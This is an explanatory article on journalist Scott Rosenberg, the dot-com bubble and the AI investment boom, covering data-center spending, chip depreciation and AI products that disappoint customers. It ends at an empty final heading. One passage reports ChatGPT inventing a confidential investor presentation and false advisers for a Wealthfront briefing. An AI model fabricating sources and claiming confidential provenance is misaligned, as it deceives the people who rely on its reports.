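# Scott Rosenberg on AI hype, the AI bubble and the dot-com comparison

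## Rosenberg's career and the dot-com boom he covered

Scott Rosenberg (born 1959) is an American journalist and editor who has written about the internet business since the mid-1990s. In 1995 he co-founded Salon, one of the first online magazines. He was its managing editor during the dot-com boom and crash, and from 2018 he edited technology coverage at the news site Axios. His career is relevant to the debate, ongoing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, over whether investment in AI companies is a bubble like the one that burst in 2000.

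Rosenberg worked in newspapers before moving to the Web. He wrote in *The spirit of startups past* (2004) that he left the San Francisco Examiner in the autumn of 1995, after a little over nine years there. *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog* describes his later career. He was Salon's first technology editor and then its managing editor from 1999 to 2004, starting that job in time to watch the bubble "first over-inflate and then collapse." He took leave in 2005 to write *Dreaming in Code* (2007), a book about a troubled software project. In July 2007 he left Salon for good to write *Say Everything* (2009), a history of blogging. He was later executive editor of the environmental news site Grist and wrote for the technology publication Backchannel.

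He joined Axios in March 2018 and rose to managing editor for technology. On December 1, 2025, he announced on his blog, Wordyard, that he had left, mostly from exhaustion with the daily news cycle, and was working on Our Web, a history of the Web planned as a podcast and newsletter. Biographies that still list him at Axios are out of date. *Glaze builds an archive*, a Wordyard post from July 2026, says he wrote more than 600 articles there in about seven years (Rosenberg, 2026).

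### What a bubble is

A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise well above what the assets' later earnings can justify. A period can be a bubble whether or not the technology behind the assets works, and identifying a bubble is not enough to predict when prices will fall.

People who argue about bubbles often confuse three claims: that a technology is useless, that its companies are overpriced, and that a crash is near. Each needs different evidence. To judge usefulness, one can look at whether people use the technology and keep using it. To judge overpricing, one has to compare a company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, with its future profits. To forecast a crash, one needs a reason to think that buyers will soon run out of money or confidence.

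Even during the boom, some writers distinguished the internet's usefulness from the price of internet shares. In *Are Internet Stocks Today's Tulips?*, the personal-finance writer Andrew Tobias rejected the comparison with the Dutch tulip craze, arguing that tulip bulbs never had any chance of improving the world economy, while the internet was already doing so. He still doubted that most people buying internet shares at those prices would do well, and asked whether investors in the early car companies had become very rich.

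The boom ran from about 1995 to March 2000. By February 2000, the largely profitless internet sector accounted for 6% of the market value of all US public companies, according to NYU Stern's *DotCom Mania*. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, more than double its level a year before (Poynter, 2015). By October 2002 it had lost about 78% of that value, and internet stocks had lost roughly 90%, according to the financial columnist Jason Zweig. Telephone companies that had laid far more optical fiber than customers would yet pay for fell too. Economists disagree about when prices first stopped reflecting earnings. DeLong and Magin (2006), in *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble*, found little sign of a significant bubble in the US stock market as a whole until about 1998, three years after the date many commentators use.

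Even people who were right about prices got the timing wrong. Kadlec (1999) wrote in *Internet Mania*, published in Time magazine that January, that the biggest bubble in 350 years would "inevitably burst." It did, but only after the Nasdaq had risen for another 14 months and more than doubled. A reader who sold that week missed that gain but avoided losing about half the investment by October 2002. Zweig advised against internet stocks in May 1999, but later warned in *From the Archives* against treating that advice as obvious, since investors really did believe that internet companies would grow faster than any companies before them.

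### Salon sells its shares

Rosenberg wrote about internet companies during the dot-com boom and edited other people's reporting on them. He was also a founder of an internet company that went public at the height of the boom.

Salon went public on June 22, 1999, selling 2,500,000 shares at $10.50 each. Salon's own list of press releases and CNNfn's *Salon IPO no page-turner* (1999) both give these figures, and the CNNfn article adds that the price was at the bottom of the expected range. The shares closed the first day at $10. The sale raised $26.3 million, about nine times the company's revenue of $2.9 million in its latest fiscal year. Barter deals, in which Salon swapped advertising space with other sites and received no cash, made up 16% of its advertising revenue. Its chief executive, Michael O'Donnell, replied to critics that Salon had spent only $12 million in four years, far less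 than comparable companies.

Salon's bank, W.R. Hambrecht, sold the company's shares by an unusual method, a "Dutch auction," in which investors' bids determine the price. In an ordinary share offering, the investment bank sets the price and decides who gets the shares, and favored clients can profit if the price jumps on the first day. An analyst told CNNfn that nobody should expect a first-day surge from an auction, because a surge would mean the company had sold too cheaply. When Google chose an auction in 2004, Rosenberg (2004), in *Once more, into the bubble?*, welcomed the choice as a belated endorsement and repeated the arguments that small investors can take part and bankers cannot enrich their friends. Those arguments are about fairness, and even a fair auction will set too high a price if bidders are too hopeful about future earnings.

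Salon spent the proceeds of its public offering on hiring, and its staff grew to roughly 140. Ten years later, Rosenberg (2009) wrote in *Salon.com IPO* that the hiring binge "looks insane, in retrospect," although everyone else was doing the same and Salon had explicitly promised investors it would hire. Layoffs began almost exactly a year after the offering. By October 2000, Salon's shares, which had once reached $15, were trading at around $1, according to Nieman Reports' *Technology Is Changing Journalism Just as It Always Has*.

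Salon's shares had sunk to five cents by October 2003, when its losses since its founding stood at $83.6 million. Rosenberg told the media journalist Simon Owens, in *How Axios tries to create truly differentiated content*, that the magazine started to break even around 2004 or 2005, helped by a membership program that had about 80,000 subscribers at its peak. In 2019 the parent company sold the site for $5 million, less than a fifth of what the 1999 offering had raised.

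Rosenberg says he "never made a cent" on the offering. Insiders could not sell at first, and by the time they could, the price was already falling. He adds that he believed in the company's future anyway. Although he reports no profit, for much of 1999 he stood to gain from high prices for internet shares while editing a magazine that reported on them.

The ban on insider selling, common in such offerings, also helps explain how the bubble worked. While founders and employees cannot sell, relatively few shares trade and the most optimistic buyers set the price. Once the ban lapses, people who know the business can sell too. NYU Stern's account of the boom describes this combination of highly optimistic individual investors followed by an immense new supply of shares from somewhat less exuberant owners.

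### What he wrote before and after the crash

Rosenberg was describing booms and busts in technology well before the dot-com boom. In *After the gold rush*, published in Salon in autumn 1996, he traced an arc that CD-ROMs and interactive television had already followed, from media infatuation through speculation to mockery and meltdown. It resembles the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle." Each round of hype, he wrote, brings "an equal and opposite trashing," often from the same pundits. He wanted to defend the Web against that trashing, and he judged its health by its users rather than by share prices. He wrote that the Web would not die until the number of people connected to it began to drop.

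Rosenberg was much less confident about the businesses built on it. Voyager, the most admired publisher of CD-ROMs, was cutting staff and leaving that market, which he took as a warning that good publishing can survive only so long without making money. He named Salon among the ventures that could end up like Voyager unless they learned to make money from their readers' attention. Three years later, when Salon went public, it had about 1.3 million visitors a month and annual revenue of less than $3 million.

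Rosenberg was wrong about the timing. Wired, the technology magazine, had just withdrawn its second attempt at a share offering, and he predicted that people would come to see this as the end of Wall Street's infatuation with anything related to the internet. The infatuation lasted more than three years after that. If DeLong and Magin's dating is right, the bubble in the wider market had not yet started when he made the prediction.

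His other signed work from before the crash does not forecast one. *No boom, no bust* (Leonard and Rosenberg, 1997) called 1997 the year in which "reality dawned on the Net" and dismissed both the paranoid and the Pollyannas. Salon's *Ten predictions for 1999* (1999), a set of jokes he wrote with Andrew Leonard and Janelle Brown, appeared less than six months before Salon went public. It predicted that the strain of an approaching share offering would drive a marketing executive to murder, and that every large media company would buy an internet company while Salon, "of course, will remain completely independent."

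Other writers gave the magazine's plainer warnings. Cavanaugh (1999), in *Bear essentials*, profiled Christopher Byron, a columnist who relished attacking internet stocks. That December, Salon's *Dot-com dogs* (1999) mocked the practice of starting a company, adding ".com" to its name and selling shares to people who hoped for a quick profit. The article noted that hardly any investor would deny that this was a bubble, yet 40 companies had filed to go public in November alone. Rosenberg deserves some credit as part of the management that published such pieces, but they are not evidence that he gave such warnings himself. He had recognized the pattern early, but he explained this particular crash after it happened.

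In May 2001, when many people took the collapse in share prices as proof that online retail had failed, Rosenberg defended Amazon in Salon's *Miles of aisles*. He granted that its share price may have been unsupportable and its expansion into hardware and appliances a mistake. But he argued that its site was a real achievement whether the company succeeded or failed, because it organized information about books so well that people came to browse as well as to buy. He disclosed that Salon had once had a business arrangement with Amazon.

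In August 2002, he made a similar distinction about Cisco, which makes the routers that direct internet traffic. The economist Paul Krugman had compared it with Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Rosenberg agreed that Cisco's stock had been a favorite of investors during the bubble, but noted that the company built and sold equipment his readers needed to load the page. He also defended its habit of paying employees and buying other companies with overvalued shares as "plain good business." A company issuing such shares may well see it that way, but the employees and the owners of the acquired companies who accepted them at the peak had less reason to.

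Rosenberg contrasted the Web with CD-ROMs, which media companies had also rushed into. The public had not bought CD-ROMs, but the Web had become a real part of many people's lives before Web companies' shares collapsed. The same week, in *Up, down, turn around*, Rosenberg (2002) agreed with Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen, who expected another boom but could not say when. Rosenberg suggested that technology executives tattoo "THIS IS A CYCLICAL BUSINESS" on their foreheads, and advised readers to sell the next time anyone declared the business cycle obsolete. He gave no date for the recovery either, and the Nasdaq reached its low two months later.

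By 2003 Rosenberg was watching for a return of dot-com thinking. An investor in the social network Friendster had called his stake "a leap of faith," reasoning that people who spent an hour at a time on the site would eventually produce revenue. Rosenberg (2003) replied that he thought everyone had given up this idea around the end of 2000. He argued that traffic has no financial significance without a sensible plan for earning money from it. In 2004 he thought Google deserved a successful public offering, but he worried that it might encourage start-ups that planned to find a business model later. He wrote that founders could no longer use inexperience as an excuse, as they could in the 1990s.

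### *Dreaming in Code*

His first book, *Dreaming in Code* (2007), is about a different way technology disappoints people. It follows the Open Source Applications Foundation, where the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor was building Chandler, an ambitious calendar program. The subtitle includes the figures "two dozen programmers, three years, 4,732 bugs". Chandler had not reached version 1.0 when the book appeared, and did so only in August 2008.

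Rosenberg discussed the project's delays alongside older writing on why software runs late, including Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. The book's best-known argument is that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because existing staff have to train them and more people have to coordinate. Chandler is a useful comparison with the dot-com stories because it was not a stock-market venture. Capable people can miss their plans by years even with no share price to promote, so a late product is weak evidence that anyone was inflating a bubble. Delays still matter to investors, because a valuation that assumes revenue in two years looks quite different if the product takes five.

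### Writing and editing at Axios

Axios, which the Politico veterans Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen launched in 2017, publishes short items made up largely of bullet points. Bold labels identify the purpose of each passage, such as "Why it matters" for the significance of the news and "Our thought bubble" for the journalists' own view. When Owens asked whether another label, "Be smart," was patronizing, Rosenberg said he would rather explain too much than too little. He saw the technology desk's job as explaining West Coast industry people and Washington policy people to each other.

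The format makes it harder to say what Rosenberg thinks. One bullet may summarize a bank's warning about AI spending and the next a company's answer to it, and his byline doesn't make either one his opinion. When two reporters share a byline, "our" view belongs to both. Rosenberg is also an editor, and an editor influences many articles that other people sign, though readers can't see how much.

It is safest to credit Rosenberg with an argument only where a byline, a newsletter credit or his own site names him, and to credit the rest to the colleagues who signed it or to Axios. Within his signed articles, passages labelled as opinion are better evidence of his view than bullets that report someone else's. His Wordyard posts avoid this problem because he writes there alone and in the first person. In the July 2026 post, which explains how an AI coding tool had just built him an archive of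 his Axios articles, he describes himself as having "largely been a gen-AI skeptic" since ChatGPT appeared.

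## The dot-com comparison and the spending on data centers

Rosenberg's clearest statement about the AI boom concerns capacity rather than share prices. In *Behind the Curtain*, an August 4, 2025 column about AI's effect on the US economy, his Axios colleagues credited him with the point that technology, and chipmaking in particular, has always been cyclical. Companies overbuild, suffer through a glut, run into a shortage and then overbuild again. The column's examples were memory chips at the start of the 1990s and internet connectivity during the dot-com boom and bust. It added that plenty of people in the AI industry believe this time is different, and that many of them never lived through the earlier cycles.

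Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025), published more than four months earlier, on March 21, ended with nearly the same sentences, followed by a forecast that AI's believers were "headed for a letdown." The overlap suggests that Rosenberg contributed to the March article, but the August credit covers only the cycle, so the forecast is Axios' own. Axios reasoned that investors were betting hundreds of billions of dollars on an explosion in demand before AI had shown much appeal to the general public or much benefit to businesses.

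In April 2023, Rosenberg wrote about the data behind AI rather than the money, telling readers of Axios (2023) that chatbots had learned from blogs, web pages and forum posts that people wrote for one another. He also edited newsletters that reported on AI spending.

Rosenberg had already called technology a cyclical business in 2002, and he expressed the same view in his 2025 remark. He did not say when the downturn would come or whether AI companies' shares were overpriced.

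A cycle like this can happen without foolish investors because chip factories and data centers take a long time to plan and build. When capacity is short, prices are high and many suppliers order more at about the same time. The new capacity arrives all at once, prices fall, and suppliers stop building until demand catches up and the next shortage begins. A glut can therefore happen even while demand is growing fast, if suppliers expected it to grow faster.

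### A real technology, and money before profits

In the dot-com comparison, a useful technology appears, investors fund it before it makes a profit, companies build too much, prices crash, and the survivors use what the others built. Rosenberg's remark covers the overbuilding and the later recovery in demand, but not how companies pay for the building or how long the equipment lasts.

By late 2025, even people who saw a bubble often accepted that the technology was real. A week after Rosenberg announced that he had left Axios, its December 8 newsletter opened with the headline "Yes, AI is in a bubble. No, it's not just hype" (Axios, 2025). His former colleagues wrote that a financial bubble would not stop AI from transforming how people live and work, but would raise the risks for investors, AI companies' partners and the economy. They quoted OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, who thought there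 "probably is a bubble" and noted that Amazon and Google had grown out of the dot-com bust. Rosenberg had made a similar distinction in 2001 and 2002, when he defended Amazon's site and Cisco's routers without defending the companies' share prices.

The case that AI is a real technology became stronger in 2026. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and other AI agents made the early skepticism look outdated, but companies then discovered how expensive it was to use AI for everything.

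Axios' *AI's hype balloon fills with investor helium* (2023) compared two forecasts from the same week. The fund manager Cathie Wood predicted that AI would triple the value of the world's stock markets, then about $100 trillion, by the end of the decade. The research firm IDC expected businesses to spend $143 billion on generative AI in 2027. That would be almost ten times as much as four years earlier, but still far too little to support Wood's prediction.

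In July 2024, an Axios newsletter that Rosenberg co-edited reported a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (Axios, 2024). Cahn took Nvidia's expected data center sales of about $150 billion a year and multiplied them by four, to cover energy and the profit margins of the companies buying the chips. That gave $600 billion in revenue that someone would have to earn. Even with generous guesses about technology companies' AI revenue, he found a shortfall of $500 billion. OpenAI, which then earned most of the industry's AI revenue, was taking in about $3.4 billion a year.

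The companies building data centers kept increasing their spending. In February 2026 Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $359 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at around $650 billion. A decade earlier the figure was $31 billion. In April Fortune (2026) reported that the 2026 total could pass $700 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, so the two outlets evidently count 2025 differently. By late July the total had reached $724 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*.

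None of this proves that the companies have built too much. In March 2025 Axios cited a report that only Nvidia's biggest customers seemed eager for its new Blackwell chips, whereas companies had scrambled for the previous generation. No glut followed that year, although the report had looked like an early sign of one. Axios (2025) reported that in October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited strong demand as the reason for investing more.

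### What happened to the fiber

Telecommunications companies did most of the overbuilding of the late 1990s. They invested about half a trillion dollars, mostly borrowed, according to The Irish Times' *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called* (2025). By August 2025, the investor Paul Kedrosky had calculated that spending on AI data centers had already passed the telecom peak and was second only to railroad spending in the 1880s.

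As Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains, people who bought dot-com shares lost a lot of money, but most of it was their own. The fiber companies had borrowed money to repay. Internet traffic was growing quickly, but not nearly quickly enough to fill their cables, and many of them went bankrupt. The fiber stayed in the ground and became the backbone of the modern internet. Because bankruptcy had wiped out much of its cost, later companies could offer online services very cheaply.

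Technology executives take comfort in that history. Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* (2025) described data centers as a hedge, because a company that built a giant one would still have it if AI went bust. People had already found new uses for Nvidia's graphics chips twice, first in bitcoin mining and then in AI. Axios also suggested a less flattering motive for the spending. The five largest technology companies held nearly $400 billion in cash, more than they could productively spend on products and researchers, and they disliked paying dividends because investors might see that as a sign that growth was over.

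Internet users got cheap bandwidth partly because the investors who had paid for the cables lost their money. The hedge also depends on resale prices. In an AI bust, many owners would be looking for other uses for the same kinds of chips at once, and neither gaming nor bitcoin mining is likely to need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them.

The companies that benefit may not be today's leaders either. *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (Axios, February 2025) said the AI splurge "almost certainly is" a bubble and compared it with the browser wars, in which Netscape and Microsoft fought to control how people reached the Web. Google, the eventual winner, did not exist in 1996. Its Chrome browser appeared only in 2008, when smartphone apps were already taking over much of the browser's role. An investor could therefore be right that AI is important and still own shares in the wrong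 companies.

### Debt and circular financing

The largest AI spenders are in much better financial shape than the fiber companies were. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two telecom companies that went bankrupt, depended on borrowing, while Microsoft or Alphabet can pay for a lot of construction with profits from established businesses. For this reason, The Irish Times thought a repeat of those failures was unlikely.

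But the spending is now large even by these companies' standards. The $400 billion in cash that Axios counted in 2025, even with Apple's included, would cover less than seven months of the other four companies' spending in 2026. The economics blogger Noah Smith warned in 2025 that lenders were putting more and more money into a single sector, and that a data center bust could set off a financial crisis. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cited a finding by the credit rating firm Moody's that the biggest technology companies had over half a trillion dollars of data center leases that do not appear on their balance sheets. Tenants generally still owe the rent on such leases if the computers inside stand idle.

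Circular financing makes it harder to judge how much of the demand is independent. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would put the money toward Nvidia chips. In such a deal, the supplier buys shares in the customer, the customer spends the cash on the supplier's products, and the supplier records a sale. The sale is real, but the supplier's own money helped create the demand. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a buyer.

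The technology analyst Benedict Evans compared the Nvidia deal with vendor financing, which was popular in the telecom bubble. Evans (2025) wrote that the data centers in the plan could cost $500 billion to $600 billion, so Nvidia's money would cover a fifth of that at most and OpenAI would have to find the rest. The $724 billion total for 2026 is about seven times the most that Nvidia said it would invest, so the deal accounts for only a small part of the boom. A newsletter that Rosenberg edited that month reported the deal in one sentence, without comment, according to Axios.

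A few customers also account for a large share of the industry's orders. In December 2025 Moody's said that nearly two-thirds of Oracle's future business commitments came from one $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Microsoft's order backlog. OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over the coming years. If it cannot raise or earn the money, even suppliers with little debt could end up building for orders that never arrive.

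### How long the chips last

A glass fiber can carry traffic for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI chip may also work for many years, but it loses value much faster because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. In March 2025 Nvidia promised that its next generation of chips, Rubin, would be twice as fast as Blackwell, which was only beginning to reach most companies' data centers. Beam (2025), in *Is AI Another Dot-Com Bubble?*, cited this rapid depreciation as a concern about the whole build-out.

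A simple calculation illustrates how much the lifetime matters, though its figures are not an estimate by any company or analyst. Suppose companies spend $700 billion and everything they buy wears out evenly over five years. Depreciation, the yearly loss of value that counts as a cost, is then $140 billion a year. If half of revenue remains after running costs such as electricity and staff, the companies need $280 billion of revenue a year to cover the depreciation.

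| Assumed lifetime | Yearly depreciation | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five years for everything | $140 billion | $280 billion |
| Three years for everything | about $233 billion | about $467 billion |
| Three years for $450 billion of chips, 20 years for $250 billion of buildings and power equipment | about $163 billion | $325 billion |

The last row is there because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. A company that overbuilds for AI will still own something useful in ten years, but much of it will be the building and its electrical connection rather than the computers.

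All three rows cover a single year's spending. If companies spend $700 billion every year, each year's depreciation adds to that of earlier years. The yearly cost reaches $700 billion in the fifth year if the equipment lasts five years, or in the third if it lasts three. Covering that cost takes $1.4 trillion of revenue, which would still leave nothing for interest or profit. But not all of the $700 billion is for AI products, since the same companies also use data centers to run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, which already earn money.

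### Earnings and paying customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November 2025 that there had been a lot of talk about an AI bubble, but "from our vantage point, we see something very different." As MPR News (2025) pointed out, the people rejecting the idea most loudly were those with the most to gain from continued spending. Their claims therefore need checking, but much of what they say holds up. Unlike Salon when it went public, the leading AI companies already sell a great deal. In July 2026, Alphabet reported an 82% increase in cloud revenue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by April 2026, according to Horne's *The Token Bill Cometh Due*.

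These figures count against the most dismissive forecasts of 2024. Anthropic alone was earning almost nine times the annual rate Axios had reported for OpenAI less than two years earlier. But its $30 billion is only about a ninth of the $280 billion in the five-year example, and Anthropic has to pay its own costs out of that revenue.

Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' capital spending, so it shows that those companies are building data centers, not that the data centers will be profitable. Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a bad investment because they profit from advertising and software, but those profits aren't evidence that the investment will pay off. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Axios in December 2025 that almost nobody except Nvidia was making much money from AI. Revenue and the spending it has to cover have both grown a great deal since then.

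### How investors reacted in 2026

Announcing more AI spending used to raise a technology company's share price, but by February 2026 it was having the opposite effect, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026). Amazon's shares fell nearly 16% in the roughly two weeks after it announced plans to spend $200 billion that year. In August the analyst Melissa Otto said in Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem* (2026) that investors were "not rewarding negative free cash flow." A company has negative free cash flow when its capital spending exceeds the cash its business brings in.

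In the days before, investors had driven down the shares of several of the biggest AI companies over their capital spending, Axios reported. In July, even after Alphabet announced the 82% rise in its cloud revenue, investors were more concerned about its spending on AI, according to PYMNTS. That figure measured recent sales, but investors needed to know whether the data centers would earn back their cost over several years.

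A 16% fall in one company's shares is much smaller than the dot-com crash, which destroyed more than $5 trillion in stock market value while US unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, according to The New York Times' *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom*. Rosenberg's cycle also includes a glut, and an 82% rise in cloud revenue is not a sign of one. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook expects 2028 to 2030 to be more revealing, because more of the new computing capacity will come online then.

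## The gap between what AI companies promise and what they deliver

The data centers will earn back their cost only if customers pay enough for the products that run in them. An AI product can disappoint customers by failing at its task, by doing the task without saving money, or by arriving years after the company said it would. Investors need to know which has happened. The company may fix a failing product in the next version, and a late product may still sell well, but customers have little reason to keep paying for one that works without saving them money.

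Rosenberg ran into versions of all three problems in one small job. He wanted a copy of the 600 or so articles he had written for Axios, whose site lists them five at a time. When people began saying in 2023 that AI could write decent code, he asked ChatGPT, and later Claude and other tools, to collect the articles for him. He says they "failed miserably for a long time." Eventually the tools seemed able to write the program, but he would still have had to set up the software to run it and manage the debugging, which was the kind of work he wanted to avoid. By July 2026 Glaze, a tool that specializes in building Mac apps, had managed it. The first version took 20 minutes and didn't work, and fixing the mistakes he reported took about another hour.

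If copying one article by hand takes a minute, 600 would have taken him ten hours, so Glaze saved him about a working day. He also says he didn't spend a penny, which is good for him but brought the company no revenue.

### Products that fail at the task

Rosenberg (2025) opened the July 3 edition of Axios's *AI+* newsletter with a fellow Axios reporter's account of ChatGPT inventing a source. The reporter had asked o3, then OpenAI's top reasoning model, for background on a planned share offering by the investment firm Wealthfront. ChatGPT returned a briefing with financial figures that it attributed to an investor presentation of about 35 pages. When the reporter asked for details, it said an investor had shared the document in confidence. Axios could not verify that the presentation existed, and its sources said the two banks ChatGPT had named were not advising Wealthfront. When the reporter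 pressed further, ChatGPT called its own account "pure conjecture."

The briefing mixed real figures with false ones, so a reader would have had to spend time checking every number, when the tool was supposed to save time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that o3 made things up more often than the model before it, so its better reasoning had not made it more reliable. But this was one error by a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes.

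Some products do what the company advertised and still have a serious flaw. NotebookLM is Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, and in September 2024 Google added a feature that turns those documents into a podcast. Google promised that two AI hosts would summarize the material, connect its topics and banter. Axios' *Google's AI podcast hosts draw crowds* (2024), published while Rosenberg ran the technology desk, called the result remarkably lifelike, down to the pauses and the "um"s. But when someone supplied a document consisting of two childish words repeated a thousand times, the hosts spent ten minutes discussing what it might mean. This is a defect in a research tool, because the hosts find significance whether or not the document has any.

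Axios concluded that the public keeps falling for AI's imitation of people, while businesses want AI to streamline their work. It predicted that such tricks "quickly become mundane." If so, a viral success is poor evidence of lasting sales. But the article gave no figures on how many listeners came back, and it based its prediction on the general observation that people get bored.

The desk was just as cautious about the claims of AI's critics. Axios' *AI+* (2025), in an edition Rosenberg hosted with his colleague Megan Morrone, discussed an MIT study of people writing short essays on their own, with Google search or with ChatGPT. Generally, the more help people had, the less connected their brain activity was. Other researchers criticized the study's small size and how it measured brain activity. The newsletter considered generative AI too new for trustworthy evidence about learning or creativity,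 which left both the promise of a golden age of learning and the fear of "brain rot" unproven.

### Products that work but save no money

In June 2016 Rosenberg gave a short talk at Botness, a conference about chatbots. He wrote afterwards that people used to imagine "intelligent agent" software would represent its user, but the new chatbots usually represented a large company instead. Such a bot can do everything the company wants without helping the person using it.

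Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future* (2025) considered a market where shops and shoppers both use bots. A shop uses AI to change its prices by the microsecond and charge each customer a different price. Shoppers can't keep up, so they get their own bots. Both sides then pay for software and electricity, though perhaps neither gets a better deal than before. A shop that gave up its bot would lose out to its rivals, so the spending continues. AI companies could earn plenty of revenue this way without making their customers any more productive. In August 2025 this was still mostly a forecast, and the article's example of AI pricing was a tool Delta Air Lines was testing.

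In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* predicted that productivity gains from AI agents would be "elusive," partly because software productivity is hard to measure. Better programs often have fewer lines of code, and counting features means comparing unlike things. The article also predicted that large groups of agents would cost more to run than they were worth unless early adopters could show that the tools were useful to everyone else. It did report that Axios itself was claiming short-term gains in product development. Rosenberg may have written the article after leaving the staff, since Axios' page about him, *Scott Rosenberg*, shows the same date, February 24. The matching date doesn't establish that he wrote it, so this report attributes the predictions to Axios.

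In June, Axios reported that a survey of 951 large companies by the consulting firm Bain had found savings from AI well below what the companies had projected, although most planned to spend more. AI still produced some savings, and the companies may have projected too much, but they had presumably used those projections to justify the expense. Axios also reported that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months, three times the planned rate, and then capped employees' use of AI. One of Uber's top executives saw no clear link between the amount of AI use and more useful features for customers.

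Amazon kept a leaderboard of how many tokens its employees used. Tokens are small pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Employees ran throwaway tasks to climb the rankings, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down. Rosenberg had criticized a similar confusion of use with revenue at Friendster in 2003. Unlike with page views, somebody usually pays for tokens, so even pointless use can bring an AI company revenue. The company may lose that revenue once customers examine what they bought, as Uber and Amazon had begun to do.

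### Late products and the hype cycle

In July 2026, Rosenberg complained that the AI industry is always two years away from superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), "no matter when you start." He compared the industry's forecasts to Elon Musk's.

A technology can miss its promised dates and still arrive. Axios' *Chatbot letdown* (2024) pointed out that usable speech recognition was always five years away until it finally worked. AI agents may be following the same course. The leading AI companies spent years promising agents that would do people's work for them, and in June Axios' *AI+* (2026) announced that agents were "here for real this time." The wait is expensive for investors because a company has to keep paying its staff and its computing bills until the product sells.

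Gartner's hype cycle, which dates from 1995, describes how expectations for a new technology often change. A breakthrough attracts attention, and expectations rise to a peak that the technology can't yet justify. Early projects go badly, and interest falls into the "trough of disillusionment." Then people learn what the technology is good for, expectations recover more slowly, and the technology settles into ordinary use. That use may be much duller than the original promise. In 2017, Rosenberg described Google's book-scanning project as a "moonshot" that had turned out far more mundane than anyone expected.

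The curve tracks expectations, which can fall even as the technology improves, and it has no dates. Virtual reality has been through several troughs, and in 2024 Axios was still unsure whether most people would ever use it.

Generative AI has been just as hard to place on the curve. On March 27, 2024, Axios reported that complaints about chatbots were "coalescing" into a trough. Inflection AI's leaders had left for Microsoft, Stability AI's chief executive had resigned, and companies were struggling to turn promising experiments into products. Gary Marcus said that, outside a few areas such as coding, businesses found the technology very cool but too unreliable to offer to their customers.

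Ina Fried, Axios' chief technology correspondent, probably wrote the article. Its writer mentions interviewing Altman on stage at the World Economic Forum, and the article was the lead item the same day in Axios' *AI+* (2024), which begins "Ina here." The newsletter includes thanks to Rosenberg and Morrone for editing it, but the writer's long-term optimism about AI is not evidence of Rosenberg's own view.

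MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a package of articles on what generative AI could do, placed the pushback against the industry's claims in 2025. In June 2026 Axios divided the bubble debate into three phases: suspicion that the technology didn't work, mania once coding agents did, and a "reckoning" over their cost. Journalists had found disillusionment in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the hype cycle can't show which of these was the trough or whether a deeper one is coming. They may not even belong on the same curve, because the complaint in 2024 was mainly that chatbots were unreliable, while in 2026 it was that agents were expensive.

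### Capable AI and disappointed investors

The 2024 doubts about what AI can do are out of date. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Computers have checked every step. In *The human voice*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) recommended Alpöge's note about the proof as "clearly and beautifully human," although AI had assisted the work.

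A result like that earns very little by itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for the problem is less than 20 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, Alpöge's employer, at its April rate. Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check whether an answer is right. Nobody has such a checker for a briefing on Wealthfront, so an employer has to pay a person to check it. Axios similarly warned in February that breakthroughs in programming would not always carry over to other fields.

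Even where AI plainly works, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. Axios reported that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can send its tasks to ChatGPT, Claude or the Chinese model DeepSeek, which makes it easier for users to switch suppliers. In 2024 Axios was already describing large price cuts within months of a model's release, often with better performance. A seller that halves its price has to sell twice as much to keep the same revenue.

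Slow adoption makes that harder. According to Axios, most of the economy was "still at the starting line" in June 2026, and the companies complaining about costs were the early adopters. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but investors cannot know how quickly it will come. Start-ups often respond with an estimate of their "total addressable market," the revenue they would have if every possible customer bought. In 2017 Rosenberg called that figure largely fictional.

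AI also costs more to run than most software. One more copy of an ordinary program costs its maker almost nothing, but every request to an AI model uses computing power, so the heaviest users on a flat monthly fee can cost a company more than they pay. Axios reported that GitHub switched its coding assistant, Copilot, to usage-based billing to make the business "sustainable," and that the change shocked heavy users. Billing by use protects the seller, but it gives customers a reason to use less or look for something cheaper. Running costs fall as models become more efficient, however, and a company can still do well if its costs fall faster than its prices. Even Altman has conceded, according to Axios, that doubts about whether this spending will produce revenue are "the most fair criticism" of AI at present.

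### Rosenberg's record on AI

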